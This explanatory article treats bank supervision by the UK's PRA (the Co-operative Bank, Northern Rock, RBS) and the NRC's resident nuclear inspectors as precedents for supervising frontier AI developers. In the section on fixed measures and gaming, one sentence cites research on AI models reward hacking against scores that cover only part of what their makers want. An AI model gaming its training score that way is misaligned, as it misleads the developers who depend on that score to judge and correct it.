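# Judgment-based supervision of banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers as a precedent for frontier AI

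## What supervision by judgment means

Judgment-based supervision is a form of regulation in which officials with access to a firm's inside information decide case by case what is unsafe and what must change. Governments use it alongside written rules in industries where a failure would hurt many people outside the firm and where the firm knows far more than the state does. The usual examples are banks, nuclear power stations and aircraft makers. Both the officials who watch particular firms over time and the agencies that employ them are called supervisors. Scholars have recently proposed this kind of supervision for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

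A decision from June 2013 shows the method at work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, had to say whether the Co-operative Bank, a mid-sized British lender, held enough capital. Capital is roughly the owners' money in a bank, the part that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. At the end of 2012 the bank had £1.7 billion of capital on £21.3 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 7.8% in the table that the Bank of England published. The PRA wanted 7%. But it first took off £1.5 billion, for losses it expected in the future and for compensation the bank would probably owe to customers it had treated badly. That left about £0.2 billion, or roughly 1%, and the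 PRA told the bank to find another £1.5 billion. (The rounded figures in the table imply a gap nearer £1.3 billion; £1.5 billion is the PRA's own number.)

Supervisors could not have reached that answer from the reported ratios alone. Of the eight large lenders in the exercise, only the Royal Bank of Scotland reported a ratio below 7%, but five fell below that level after the adjustments. The deduction for losses and compensation removed nearly nine-tenths of the Co-operative Bank's capital and none of Standard Chartered's. The 7% level was also not a standing rule at the time. The Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) completes capital shortfall exercise with major UK banks* (2013) presents it as a level the PRA "has judged" that each firm should target. The Bank of England's *PRA sets out key decisions on capital standards* (2013) makes it the regular expectation only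 from January 2014.

Later events mostly supported the PRA's judgment. When the bank announced its half-year results in August 2013, the PRA said it had anticipated the likely scale and source of the losses (Bank of England, *PRA statements on bank capital and leverage ratios released in 2013*, 2013). The bank then failed the Bank of England's first stress test of the sector, a simulated downturn that left its capital "exhausted" (quoted in Central Banking, *First BoE stress test uncovers capital shortfall*). Neither event is quite independent evidence, because the Bank of England ran the test itself and supervisors had pushed banks since late 2012 to set aside more for bad loans. *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* (Zelmer, 2019) found that this pressure contributed to a major increase in the bank's provisions.

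### Inside information and discretion

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* reduces supervision to two elements, information gathering and discretionary authority. Supervisors may read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level, and they do so routinely, even when they don't suspect an offence. They then choose a response, which may be informal advice, a demand for changes, a delay to a new product or a formal penalty.

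An essay that builds on Wills, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, argues that the first element brings some of the second with it, because an official who may ask for anything beyond the standard reports has to use discretion in deciding what to ask for. Discretion over remedies is a further step, and the information is worth much less without it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2015), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, reports that the rating agency Moody's cut the Co-operative Bank's debt rating by six levels on 9 May 2013, weeks before the PRA announced its figure. Moody's could warn investors, but it could not make the bank raise capital. The PRA could, and it could also decide how hard to press. It let the bank raise £1 billion in 2013 and the rest during 2014.

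Supervisors exercise this judgment within a legal framework. British banks must always meet a set of minimum requirements, the Threshold Conditions, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) judges, among other things, whether a bank is likely to go on meeting them. The Bank of England's *The Prudential Regulation Authority’s approach to banking supervision* (2023) describes how supervisors examine where and how a bank makes its money, what risks it takes and, at the more important banks, whether its own forecasts are plausible. A bank can meet every current requirement and still be judged poorly because its business model is failing but has not yet produced losses. If the PRA concludes that safeguards alone cannot reduce the risk enough, it expects the bank to change its plans.

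### Rules, approvals, audits and lawsuits

An official whose only job was to enforce a 7% minimum would have seen the bank's 7.8% and taken no action. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules give firms certainty and are easy to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Lawmakers can instead write a broad principle, such as a duty to run the bank prudently. Someone must still judge whether a particular bank is prudent, ideally before it fails, so Schuett and colleagues pair their principles for AI with close oversight of how companies apply them.

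One-off approval is another approach, in which a regulator examines a product closely before it goes on sale and mostly leaves it alone afterwards. This works when the danger is greatest at launch. The Co-operative Bank's troubles show the limits of approval. In 2009 the bank merged with the Britannia Building Society. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the PRA's predecessor, approved the merger knowing that the combined balance sheet had weaknesses and that the bank might need more capital in the coming years. Zelmer considers the decision understandable because the FSA feared that a collapse of Britannia would spread panic to similar lenders. But it still mattered how closely anyone watched the loans over the next three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a similar distinction for AI, arguing that statutes should cover large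 developers rather than particular models or uses.

Financial auditors return every year, but they check whether the accounts follow accounting standards. Under the standards of the time, banks recorded a loan loss only once they had incurred it. The Co-operative Bank therefore looked much like its peers on the usual indicators. Those indicators left out refinancing risk, the chance that a borrower cannot replace a loan when it falls due, for instance because the property securing it has lost value. The bank had more of this risk than its peers. According to Zelmer, nobody addressed it in depth until early 2012, partly because the FSA's supervisors relied too heavily on the external auditors and on reviews by consultants. The supervisors also did not object when the bank changed how it accounted for a new computer system in 2010, which kept the spending from reducing its capital as the project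 progressed. When the bank abandoned the project in 2013, its capital took the loss all at once. A supervisor looking beyond the accounting would have asked what a half-built system was worth to a bank in difficulty.

Liability makes a firm pay for harm after the event. The prospect of paying may deter it, but a bank that has collapsed cannot compensate everyone it has hurt. Liability and supervision can also work together. Part of the PRA's £1.5 billion deduction was for compensation, so the PRA took those payments into account before they were due.

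### Why a fixed measure invites gaming

When a regulator relies on fixed measures alone, larger rewards and penalties can backfire. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which considers an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, critics of such schemes expect the teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and good writing. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may neglect the machines. The result depends on the tasks competing for the same limited attention, so that rewarding one draws effort away from the others.

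Suppose a bank's risk staff have 100 hours to divide between keeping the reported capital ratio up and checking whether borrowers will be able to refinance. Assume that the safety each job yields is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours do the most good, and that both jobs matter equally to the public. If the bank also weights them equally, it spends 50 hours on each. Now suppose a regulator who can see only the ratio starts to reward a high ratio, and the bank comes to give the ratio twice the weight of the loan checks, then three times. The best split under the bank's own weighting is proportional to the squares of the weights, so the bank spends 80 hours on the ratio and 20 on the loan checks at double weight, and 90 and 10 at triple weight.

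| Weight the bank gives the ratio | Hours on the ratio | Hours on loan checks | Safety the regulator can see | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

Each increase in the reward improves the visible figure and makes the bank less safe. The example slightly overstates the problem because the hours are fixed, so a reward can only shift effort between tasks. In practice a reward may also increase total effort, and then some reward is worth having. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general conclusion is only that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives the same pattern for AI models trained against a score that covers only part of what their makers want.

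Banks respond to measures. The largest international banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, according to a score of their importance to the world's financial system, and they report the data for that score as of the end of the business year. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz used data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022 to compare those just below a threshold for a higher surcharge with the rest. The two groups behaved alike before the surcharges began in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives business at year-end much more than the others did. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of year-end reductions to the surcharge, or 3% to 5% of the face value of all derivatives worldwide.

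This manipulation of timing is cruder than neglecting an unmeasured task, and a better rule would prevent much of it. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standard, has proposed using averages over the whole year. Even refinancing risk is now partly covered by the rules, through a newer accounting standard that requires banks to look further ahead for losses. Gaming is therefore a reason to have someone who can find a problem in the years before a rule covers it, not a reason to give up on rules.

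### What judgment adds and what it costs

A supervisor can examine things it hasn't announced in advance. The bank in the earlier example gives triple weight to whichever job the regulator rewards. Suppose the supervisor will examine either the ratio or the loan checks, with equal odds, and the bank learns which only after it has spent its 100 hours. Each job then has an expected weight of two, so the bank goes back to splitting its hours evenly. Unseen exams work the same way, since students who can't predict the questions have reason to study the whole syllabus.

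*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this idea formally and finds that hiding the weights reduces gaming but exposes whoever is assessed to more risk. A published scheme does better if the firm is not cautious enough to hedge, or if the public has no strong need for balanced effort across tasks. The model also assumes that the choice of weights is unpredictable. Real supervisors have habits, and a firm that has met the same team for five years can probably guess most of the questions.

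The same freedom means that similar firms may face different demands and cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the supervisor. Wills concedes both points, and adds that overzealous supervisors could block useful innovation and that their access to company secrets makes them a target for hackers. The PRA accepts that some of its judgments will prove wrong in hindsight, and regularly has people who do not supervise the firm review them.

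Outsiders find it hard to check a decision that rests on confidential information. The published table gives a single figure for the Co-operative Bank's deduction and does not divide it between loan losses and compensation. The figure mattered to investors because the bank filled the gap by issuing new shares and debt in exchange for cash and its existing debt and preference shares. The FCA notes that this significantly reduced the value of investors' holdings. Zelmer's review of the supervisors' performance came out in March 2019, almost six years later. Its main criticism was of delay. Stress tests in 2009 had already shown signs of weakness in the loans, and Zelmer "firmly" believed that the FSA should have examined the loans' quality sooner.

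Discretion also makes it easier for a regulator to serve the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's, a problem known as regulatory capture, because a lenient judgment is harder to spot than an unenforced rule. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision can, and the aim matters enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

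### Three agencies that work this way

The PRA and two American agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), have made quite different choices about how close their staff should be to the firms they supervise.

| | NRC | PRA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it oversees | Nuclear power plants and other civilian uses of nuclear material | Banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms | Aircraft design and production, airlines, pilots and air traffic |
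| Where its staff sit | Resident inspectors at the plants, with colleagues in regional offices and at headquarters | Mainly in the Bank of England's own offices | In its own offices, while authorised employees of manufacturers do much of the checking |
| What it can order | Changes to a plant, fines, a shutdown | More capital, changes to business plans, limits on activities | Design changes, suspension of certificates, the grounding of aircraft |
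| Who pays | Mostly the plants and other licence holders, through fees | The firms, through fees | Mostly taxes on air travel, freight and fuel, with some general taxation |

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* attributes the difference between the NRC and the PRA to the kind of work each does, because much of what can go wrong at a nuclear plant is physical, whereas supervisors can examine nearly everything in a bank from a distance.

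Scholars cite these agencies because each oversees firms that understand their own technology better than the government does, as frontier AI companies also do. AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators see some of their internal evidence, and the agencies give these companies a working example of what an evaluator might inspect and what should happen after a bad result.

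## Placing inspectors inside the firm: the US nuclear resident inspectors

The NRC keeps at least two of its own employees at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. These resident inspectors are based at the plant and typically live nearby. The agency can therefore watch daily work that it would otherwise know only from the company's records. The inspectors also spend their days among the people they inspect, which has worried the NRC since it first proposed the programme.

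### Why the inspectors moved in

Until the late 1970s, inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) that they spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. They spent the rest preparing for visits, assessing what they had seen and writing it up. Even at the plant, they spent much of their time reading records, according to GAO's 1983 follow-up, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore had to place a good deal of trust in what the companies wrote down.

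In June 1974, shortly before the NRC took over from the Atomic Energy Commission, two inspectors moved, as a trial, to places from which they could cover four reactor sites between them. Staff concluded that this made better use of an inspector's time. A study in April 1977 compared five options, from keeping visiting inspectors to posting an inspector in the control room around the clock. It recommended a full-time inspector at each site, without round-the-clock cover. GAO thought the study's criteria "very subjective", but the NRC's commissioners accepted the recommendation in June 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors moved to 20 sites in 1978.

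In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC came under heavy pressure to post more residents, and sooner, and it planned to have 174 by the end of fiscal 1981. Spending on the programme rose from about $2.7 million in fiscal 1978 to $11.4 million in fiscal 1982. By December 1982 there were residents at 82 sites, including plants still under construction.

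### The doubts of 1979

GAO's auditors supported the new programme, provided it added to the regional inspections rather than replacing them. They had several doubts about how it would work.

One concern was whether resident inspectors would stay objective. A resident would soon be on first-name terms with much of the workforce and might begin to defend the plant against outsiders, taking criticism of it personally. The NRC tried to prevent this with a code of conduct that restricted the whole family's social life, down to the clubs an inspector's wife joined and the children's "best friends". GAO considered a strict code necessary, but expected it to make the job lonely and hard to fill. In March 1980 the NRC told Congress that it would choose experienced people, limit each posting to three years, keep residents in frequent contact with regional supervisors and aim for two residents at every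 operating site. At first, its budget did not cover two residents at every site.

GAO also asked whether residents should watch work or read records. They were supposed to watch, but the NRC had assigned them so many routine paperwork checks that they had little time to follow up their own suspicions. One resident complained that the procedures were "of a 'cookbook nature'". On average, residents spent 20% to 25% of their time on clerical work. Some spent six to eight hours a week collecting their mail, because the NRC feared that a company might tamper with letters delivered to the plant. The NRC agreed that residents should observe more, and its current manual still ranks observation above document review.

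Companies could usually predict when a regional inspector would make an unannounced visit, and getting through the gate could take 30 minutes, which gave them enough warning. A resident inspector could walk into the control room unescorted at any time. GAO therefore saw little further use for unannounced regional visits, except to check security.

Training was weaker. Residents had seven days on a control-room simulator, whereas a reactor operator normally had two to three months. Everyone bound for a pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, trained on a Westinghouse simulator even if another company had designed the plant. GAO wanted training specific to the plant and comparable to an operator's. The requirements in a 2022 NRC description of the job partly meet that standard. New inspectors must satisfy a board of at least three examiners, and every three years they take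 a refresher course on their plant's reactor technology.

The auditors found that NRC officials disagreed even about what a resident should do on seeing a safety valve open when it should be shut. Some thought the resident should only observe, while others wanted the resident at least to tell the company. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual now in force, requires inspectors to alert the company at once and never to let an unsafe act continue in order to build a case for a penalty. Inspectors may not act as consultants, though, so they can point out that a draft procedure breaks a requirement but cannot help rewrite it.

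### A resident's work

NRC regulations give residents a right of access to the plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, calls that access "unfettered" in its statement *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. On a typical day a resident reads the control-room log, watches the operators, walks through part of the plant and observes a test or a repair. The resident also checks whether the company has fixed the faults on its own list of known faults, and asks employees whether anything worries them. Employees can bring safety allegations directly to the residents.

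At least one resident inspector or qualified substitute should be at the plant every weekday, and the NRC tries to avoid gaps of more than three working days. Inspectors must also work at least 50 hours a year at night, at weekends or on holidays. They should avoid a predictable schedule for these hours, so that staff have reason to follow procedures outside normal hours too.

Nobody can check a whole nuclear plant, so much of a resident inspector's discretion lies in choosing what to examine. The manual lists topics such as fire protection and flood defences and sets a minimum number of samples for each, but the inspector decides which rooms, pumps or repairs to sample. The NRC asks for a "smart" sample rather than a random one, which means looking where a failure could do the most harm. To find those places, inspectors consult a risk model of the plant, which estimates how separate failures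 might combine to damage the reactor core. They can also depart from the list when they find something unforeseen.

A smart sample should catch serious problems sooner than a random one. But it can't show how common problems are in the plant as a whole, because the inspector deliberately chose items that aren't typical. The NRC assumes that a company that handles its most important equipment properly has sound processes in general. That is reasonable, but inspectors could still miss a fault in equipment that the risk model ranks low.

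Residents discuss problems with the company as they go, under a "no surprises" principle, and present their preliminary results at a formal meeting. The NRC then publishes the assessment in a quarterly report, as NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* explains. The PRA gives a bank's depositors no comparable report.

### From a finding to a response

The Reactor Oversight Process turns inspectors' observations into action. In 2000 it replaced a form of assessment that critics considered inconsistent and "highly subjective", in the words of NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). It left inspectors fairly free to choose where to look, but prescribed much of what happens after they find something.

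Suppose a resident watches a test of an emergency cooling pump and doubts that the pump could have delivered enough water in an accident. The resident first has to establish that the company fell short of a requirement or standard, and that the lapse was more than minor. Under criteria that the commissioners approved in March 2026, a lapse is more than minor only if it had an actual effect. The lapse qualifies if the pump would not have worked, but not if a mistaken calculation merely left the pump with less spare capacity than intended. The company still has to correct a minor lapse, but the NRC normally leaves it out of the published report. Inspectors do not track minor lapses individually, although they may consider them in a half-yearly review of trends.

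A problem that passes this screening becomes a finding and receives a colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red mean progressively more. For the pump, specialists would estimate how much the fault had raised the chance of damage to the reactor core, which depends partly on how long the pump was out of order. NRC managers review the resident's assessment and may change it.

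The colour then goes into a table called the action matrix, along with performance indicators, which are figures that companies report themselves. A plant with nothing worse than green stays in the first column and receives only the baseline inspections that every plant gets. A white, yellow or red finding generally leads to extra inspections into the causes, which are more extensive for plants with worse overall records. One of the later columns is for "unacceptable performance". NRC staff who want to depart from the response in the table have to justify doing so in a memorandum.

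Judgment matters most at the start of this sequence, when the resident decides to watch that test and to doubt its result. It matters again when managers ask whether a fault is isolated or a sign of something wider. The manual warns that inspectors who only cite individual violations may get symptoms corrected while the causes remain. Between those two points, the procedure leaves much less room for judgment. A resident who senses that a plant is getting worse cannot move it to another column based on that impression. The PRA made the Co-operative Bank raise capital for losses that had not yet happened, whereas under the NRC's new criteria a fault that might make equipment unreliable in future counts as minor.

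The NRC had reasons for limiting discretion here. Its regional offices used to record widely different numbers of green findings, with the gap peaking in 2013. Companies could fairly complain that their record depended on where their plant was. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but NRC staff still thought the old screening questions left room for subjective answers.

### How long to leave an inspector in place

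The longer residents stay, the better they know the plant and its staff. The NRC has changed the time limit on their postings five times.

| From | Longest stay at one site | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and rising costs of moving house |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
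| 1998 | 7 years | Savings on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

Most of these changes were made for financial or recruitment reasons, and hardly any because of new evidence about objectivity. In its 1983 report, GAO had argued against any compulsory moves. Residents told the auditors that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant, and some said that faults that had looked isolated in their first months later formed a pattern. The auditors also noted that Canada had stationed two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and that its regulator had not identified any potential cases of lost objectivity.

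The NRC returned to the question in December 1997, when its *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* compared residents' experience with that of residents in 1994. Each site typically had one senior resident and one or more ordinary residents.

| Average years | April 1994 | November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: with the NRC | 5.37 | 5.13 |
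| Residents: at the current site | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| Senior residents: with the NRC | 10.31 | 9.84 |
| Senior residents: at the current site | 2.33 | 2.13 |

These figures count years served so far, not completed postings. If staffing were steady and everyone stayed for the full five years then allowed, the average resident would have been on site for two and a half years. The actual average of 1.36 years implies completed stays of less than three years. Rising turnover at the time lowers the average a little, but most residents clearly left for reasons other than the five-year limit. Many residents in 1997 had hardly been at their plant long enough to know it well.

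The number of resident inspectors who left the programme rose from 19 (11%) in fiscal 1994 to 39 (22%) in fiscal 1997. Most took other jobs in the NRC, but 17 of the 39 left the agency, and only one of those retired.

The paper gives much less evidence on objectivity. It cites "past experience", but no data, for its view that the five-year limit apparently helped. Figures therefore supported long postings, while the case for short ones rested on a plausible worry. That worry could still be right, since lost objectivity is far harder to count than resignations.

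The current limit of ten years has some exceptions. A regional administrator can extend a posting by a few months so that a resident can move in summer, and longer extensions need approval from headquarters. Residents can return to a former plant after at least four years elsewhere. Promotion to senior resident at the same site does not restart the ten-year period.

An NRC survey of other agencies found that the Department of Energy doesn't limit how long its representatives can stay at nuclear and research sites. Most stay for their whole career, and the department has no concerns about their objectivity. The comparison is imperfect because the department oversees contractors at its own facilities, whereas the NRC regulates private companies.

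### Other ways to protect objectivity

Besides the time limit, the NRC requires residents to tell their managers about any existing ties to plant staff or contractors, and it discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. The rules that GAO reprinted in 1983 barred inspectors from owning shares in the companies they regulated and from seeking a job with a company while dealing with it for the NRC. Inspectors also could not accept meals, except for a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. The NRC suspended one regional inspector for 30 days without pay for taking free tickets to an entertainment event.

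Under the same rules, residents had to spend at least a week a year inspecting at another site, and a regional manager had to join them at their own plant every quarter. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary postings elsewhere. One said that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, and that they learn to do this by seeing other plants.

Supervisors also had to assess each inspector's objectivity once a year. They looked for patterns over time, and both hostility and favouritism towards a company counted against an inspector. Under other criteria, an objective inspector would generally agree with regional managers about how serious an event was, and would support the final decisions of NRC management. An inspector who had noticed a danger that the managers had missed might have been rated poorly on these criteria.

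### Filling the posts

The NRC's policy is to assign two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three, with more where the reactors differ in design. In 2022 it had about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Residents come from the Navy's nuclear programme, from industry or straight from university.

The NRC has had difficulty finding resident inspectors from the start. In the year to November 1980, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left, up from 3.5% the year before. Most were regional inspectors who had been told to move to a plant or expected to be. In 1983 the NRC estimated that a resident would lose about $7,700 on each move. By 1997, vacancies attracted "essentially no applicants" from within the agency, and trainees often went to a plant within six months of joining and finished qualifying there. In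 the same period, the NRC was halving the staff time for its training scheme.

Residents now receive a special salary scale and payments for relocating and for staying in the job. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) concluded that the agency was good at keeping staff but could recruit better. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) noted that the seven-year limit forced residents to leave their communities. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised the limit to ten years that September, citing "continued difficulty" in filling the posts.

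### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The baseline programme took about 2,165 hours per site per year in 2000 and still took just over 2,000 at the start of 2025. These hours include the work of both resident and regional inspectors but exclude preparation and report-writing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 required it to remove unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the agency instructed inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of a middle figure. In February 2026 its staff proposed much larger changes.

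| Hours per site per year | January 2025 | Staff proposal, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| How the company finds and fixes problems, performance indicators, follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The proposal would cut inspection from about 39 hours a week to 24. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved it on 25 March, with some changes. The staff had wanted to replace the existing engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a yearly one of 175 hours. The commissioners made it once every three years, or about 58 hours a year according to NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The staff had also proposed that the residents take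 over from the specialist team that checks how a company finds and fixes its own problems, but the commissioners kept a smaller team with less frequent visits. The final total will therefore differ somewhat from 1,245 hours. The Nuclear Energy Institute puts it at over 1,200. Security hours may also be higher than in the table, at between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

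Every plant keeps at least two residents, but the proposal cuts their usual inspections by 232 hours a year at each site. They would spend part of that time helping with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to do, and would stand by for other needs. The commissioners ordered extra training for this, and want regional inspectors to be able to work on licensing new reactors. In 1979 GAO insisted that the NRC not weaken its regional specialists as it added residents. The agency is now protecting the residents and cutting mainly elsewhere.

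The staff argue that plants have become safer. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or faults that could have led towards serious damage) has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Unplanned reactor shutdowns have roughly halved. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014, though this is weaker evidence because the NRC also changed how it rated security findings.

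The staff acknowledged that without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and notice early signs of decline later. The official who signed for one of the four regional offices refused to concur. The NRC has not published the dissent, which concerned the new screening of findings. A letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of all its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

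### Whether residents make plants safer

In 1979 GAO found that the NRC had no way of measuring whether resident inspectors had improved safety. One resident had reported 14 violations in a year and another only two. Officials could not tell whether a resident reported few violations because the plant was good, because the inspector had lost objectivity or because the inspector left the paperwork to regional colleagues. A study for the NRC's 1980 report to Congress collected the opinions of NRC staff and companies, who mostly considered the programme an improvement.

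The fall in accident precursors since 2000 does not show whether resident inspectors make plants safer, because every operating plant had them during that period. The NRC's staff credit better maintenance and changes to equipment, among other things. Having residents also does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning, as the severe corrosion found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002 showed.

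The staff's 2026 review contains somewhat better evidence. Over ten years inspectors recorded 972 findings about how companies identify and fix problems. Twelve were white, and all twelve came from everyday inspections or follow-up of particular problems, not from the specialist team's visits every two years. That favours regular contact with a plant over an occasional large visit, although twelve is a small number and regional inspectors share the credit with residents. Green findings also dropped to a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The disruption evidently led inspectors to find fewer problems, but the figures do not show whether plants were less safe during that time.

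The staff concede that they cannot calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs. They plan to review the new programme by December 2028. Since the NRC is cutting baseline hours at every plant at once, the reviewers will have no plants on the old schedule to compare with.

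## Judging a bank's future risks: the UK Prudential Regulation Authority

The PRA has a set procedure for objecting to risks at a bank that is still profitable and within every limit, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly report existing faults. Much of the procedure makes sense only in light of two failures by the PRA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA).

### How the FSA missed Northern Rock and RBS

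Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, depended heavily on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other banks and professional investors rather than household savers. These banks and investors can stop renewing their loans within weeks, and many did in August 2007. In September savers began the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The Treasury guaranteed up to £51 billion of Northern Rock's liabilities and nationalised the bank in February 2008, according to the National Audit Office (2009), which audits public spending. The *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, from a committee of MPs, put most of the blame on the directors and their "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

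The FSA had paid Northern Rock little attention. According to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, FSA chief executive Hector Sants told MPs that only three of the regulator's more than 2,000 staff were permanently attached to the bank, although other teams visited. Supervisors held eight scheduled meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. Moore's *The blame game* (2008) reports that five of these took place on one day and two were by telephone, while the five largest retail banks had an average of 43 meetings. In early 2006 an FSA panel lengthened the gap between the bank's full assessments from two years to three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* reports that the panel was given no serious financial analysis.

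The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is the more instructive case because its supervisors met with it constantly. The government put £45.5 billion into RBS to prevent its collapse in October 2008. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) found that, with one exception, the supervisors had largely done what their managers expected of them.

| | Northern Rock | RBS |
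|---|---|---|
| Supervisors assigned | 3 | 7 in early 2005, 4.5 in October 2007 |
| Scheduled meetings | 8, from January 2005 to August 2007 | 119, from January 2005 to October 2008 |
| Planned gap between full assessments | 36 months | 24 months |
| List of required actions after the last full assessment | No | Yes |

Supervisors met RBS 511 times, counting unscheduled meetings, compared with an average of 472 for its peers. But they mainly checked whether RBS had suitable committees and controls. The FSA did not consider it supervisors' job to question a bank's overall strategy. It also offered lighter supervision, called a "regulatory dividend", to firms that co-operated and had good controls. RBS received one in both 2006 and 2007.

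In 2007 RBS led a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which had given it little more information than "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS did not need the FSA's approval, and the FSA did not examine the risks in detail. The FSA team that might have examined them was also supervising Barclays, which was bidding for the same bank.

In 2005 the supervisors identified RBS's heavy lending on commercial property as a key risk. They could have capped the lending or demanded more capital, but they chose to have RBS improve its stress tests, and they did not reconsider when RBS made little progress. They also showed RBS's chief executive a draft of their 2005 letter to the board, and accepted a change that may have weakened a warning about how the bank managed the risks of its corporate lending.

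Better judgment might not have saved Northern Rock or RBS. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, quotes Sants as calling it "impossible to judge" whether proper supervision would have changed the outcome. The FSA thought weak international capital rules contributed more to RBS's failure than its own supervision did. RBS's best-quality capital was about 2% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007, by the definition regulators adopted after the crisis. The new standard required at least 9.5% in normal times, which would have prevented RBS from launching the bid.

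### A bank that passes its ratios

When the PRA took over in April 2013, its three principles were to rely on judgment, look ahead and concentrate on the largest risks. An invented lender, Tarn Bank, shows how they work. It has £17 billion of mortgages, £1.5 billion of cash and government bonds, and £1.5 billion of other assets. It funds these assets as follows.

| Source of money | £ billion |
|---|---|
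| Household deposits | 10.0 |
| Wholesale loans due within 30 days | 0.5 |
| Wholesale loans due in days 31 to 90 | 4.0 |
| Wholesale loans due after more than a year | 4.3 |
| Owners' capital | 1.2 |
| Total | 20.0 |

Tarn's capital is about 16% of its risk-weighted assets, which is ample. It also passes two standard tests of funding. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio is a bank's liquid assets (cash and what it can quickly sell) divided by the cash it would lose in a bad month. If savers withdrew 5% of their deposits and no wholesale lender renewed its loans, Tarn would lose £1 billion. It has £1.5 billion in liquid assets, so its ratio is 150%, against a minimum of 100%. The Net Stable Funding Ratio is the funding likely to last a year divided by the amount the bank's assets require. With typical weights, Tarn has about £15.0 billion and needs £12.6 billion, a ratio of 119%.

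Tarn's weakness shows up just after the 30 days that the first test covers. If wholesale lenders stay away for 90 days and savers withdraw another 5% of the original deposits after the first month, Tarn has to pay out £5.5 billion in total. It has £0.5 billion left on day 30, loses £75 million a day from then on and runs out of money on day 37. This assumption about savers is mild compared with how fast depositors left Silicon Valley Bank in California in 2023.

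### From legal minimum to risk score

Supervisors begin with the Threshold Conditions, which are the legal minimum, and eight Fundamental Rules. The rules are broad duties, such as keeping adequate financial resources at all times and dealing openly with regulators. Tarn can argue that it complies with all the conditions and rules today. But it would fail within weeks if the markets closed, so supervisors can doubt that it will continue to comply.

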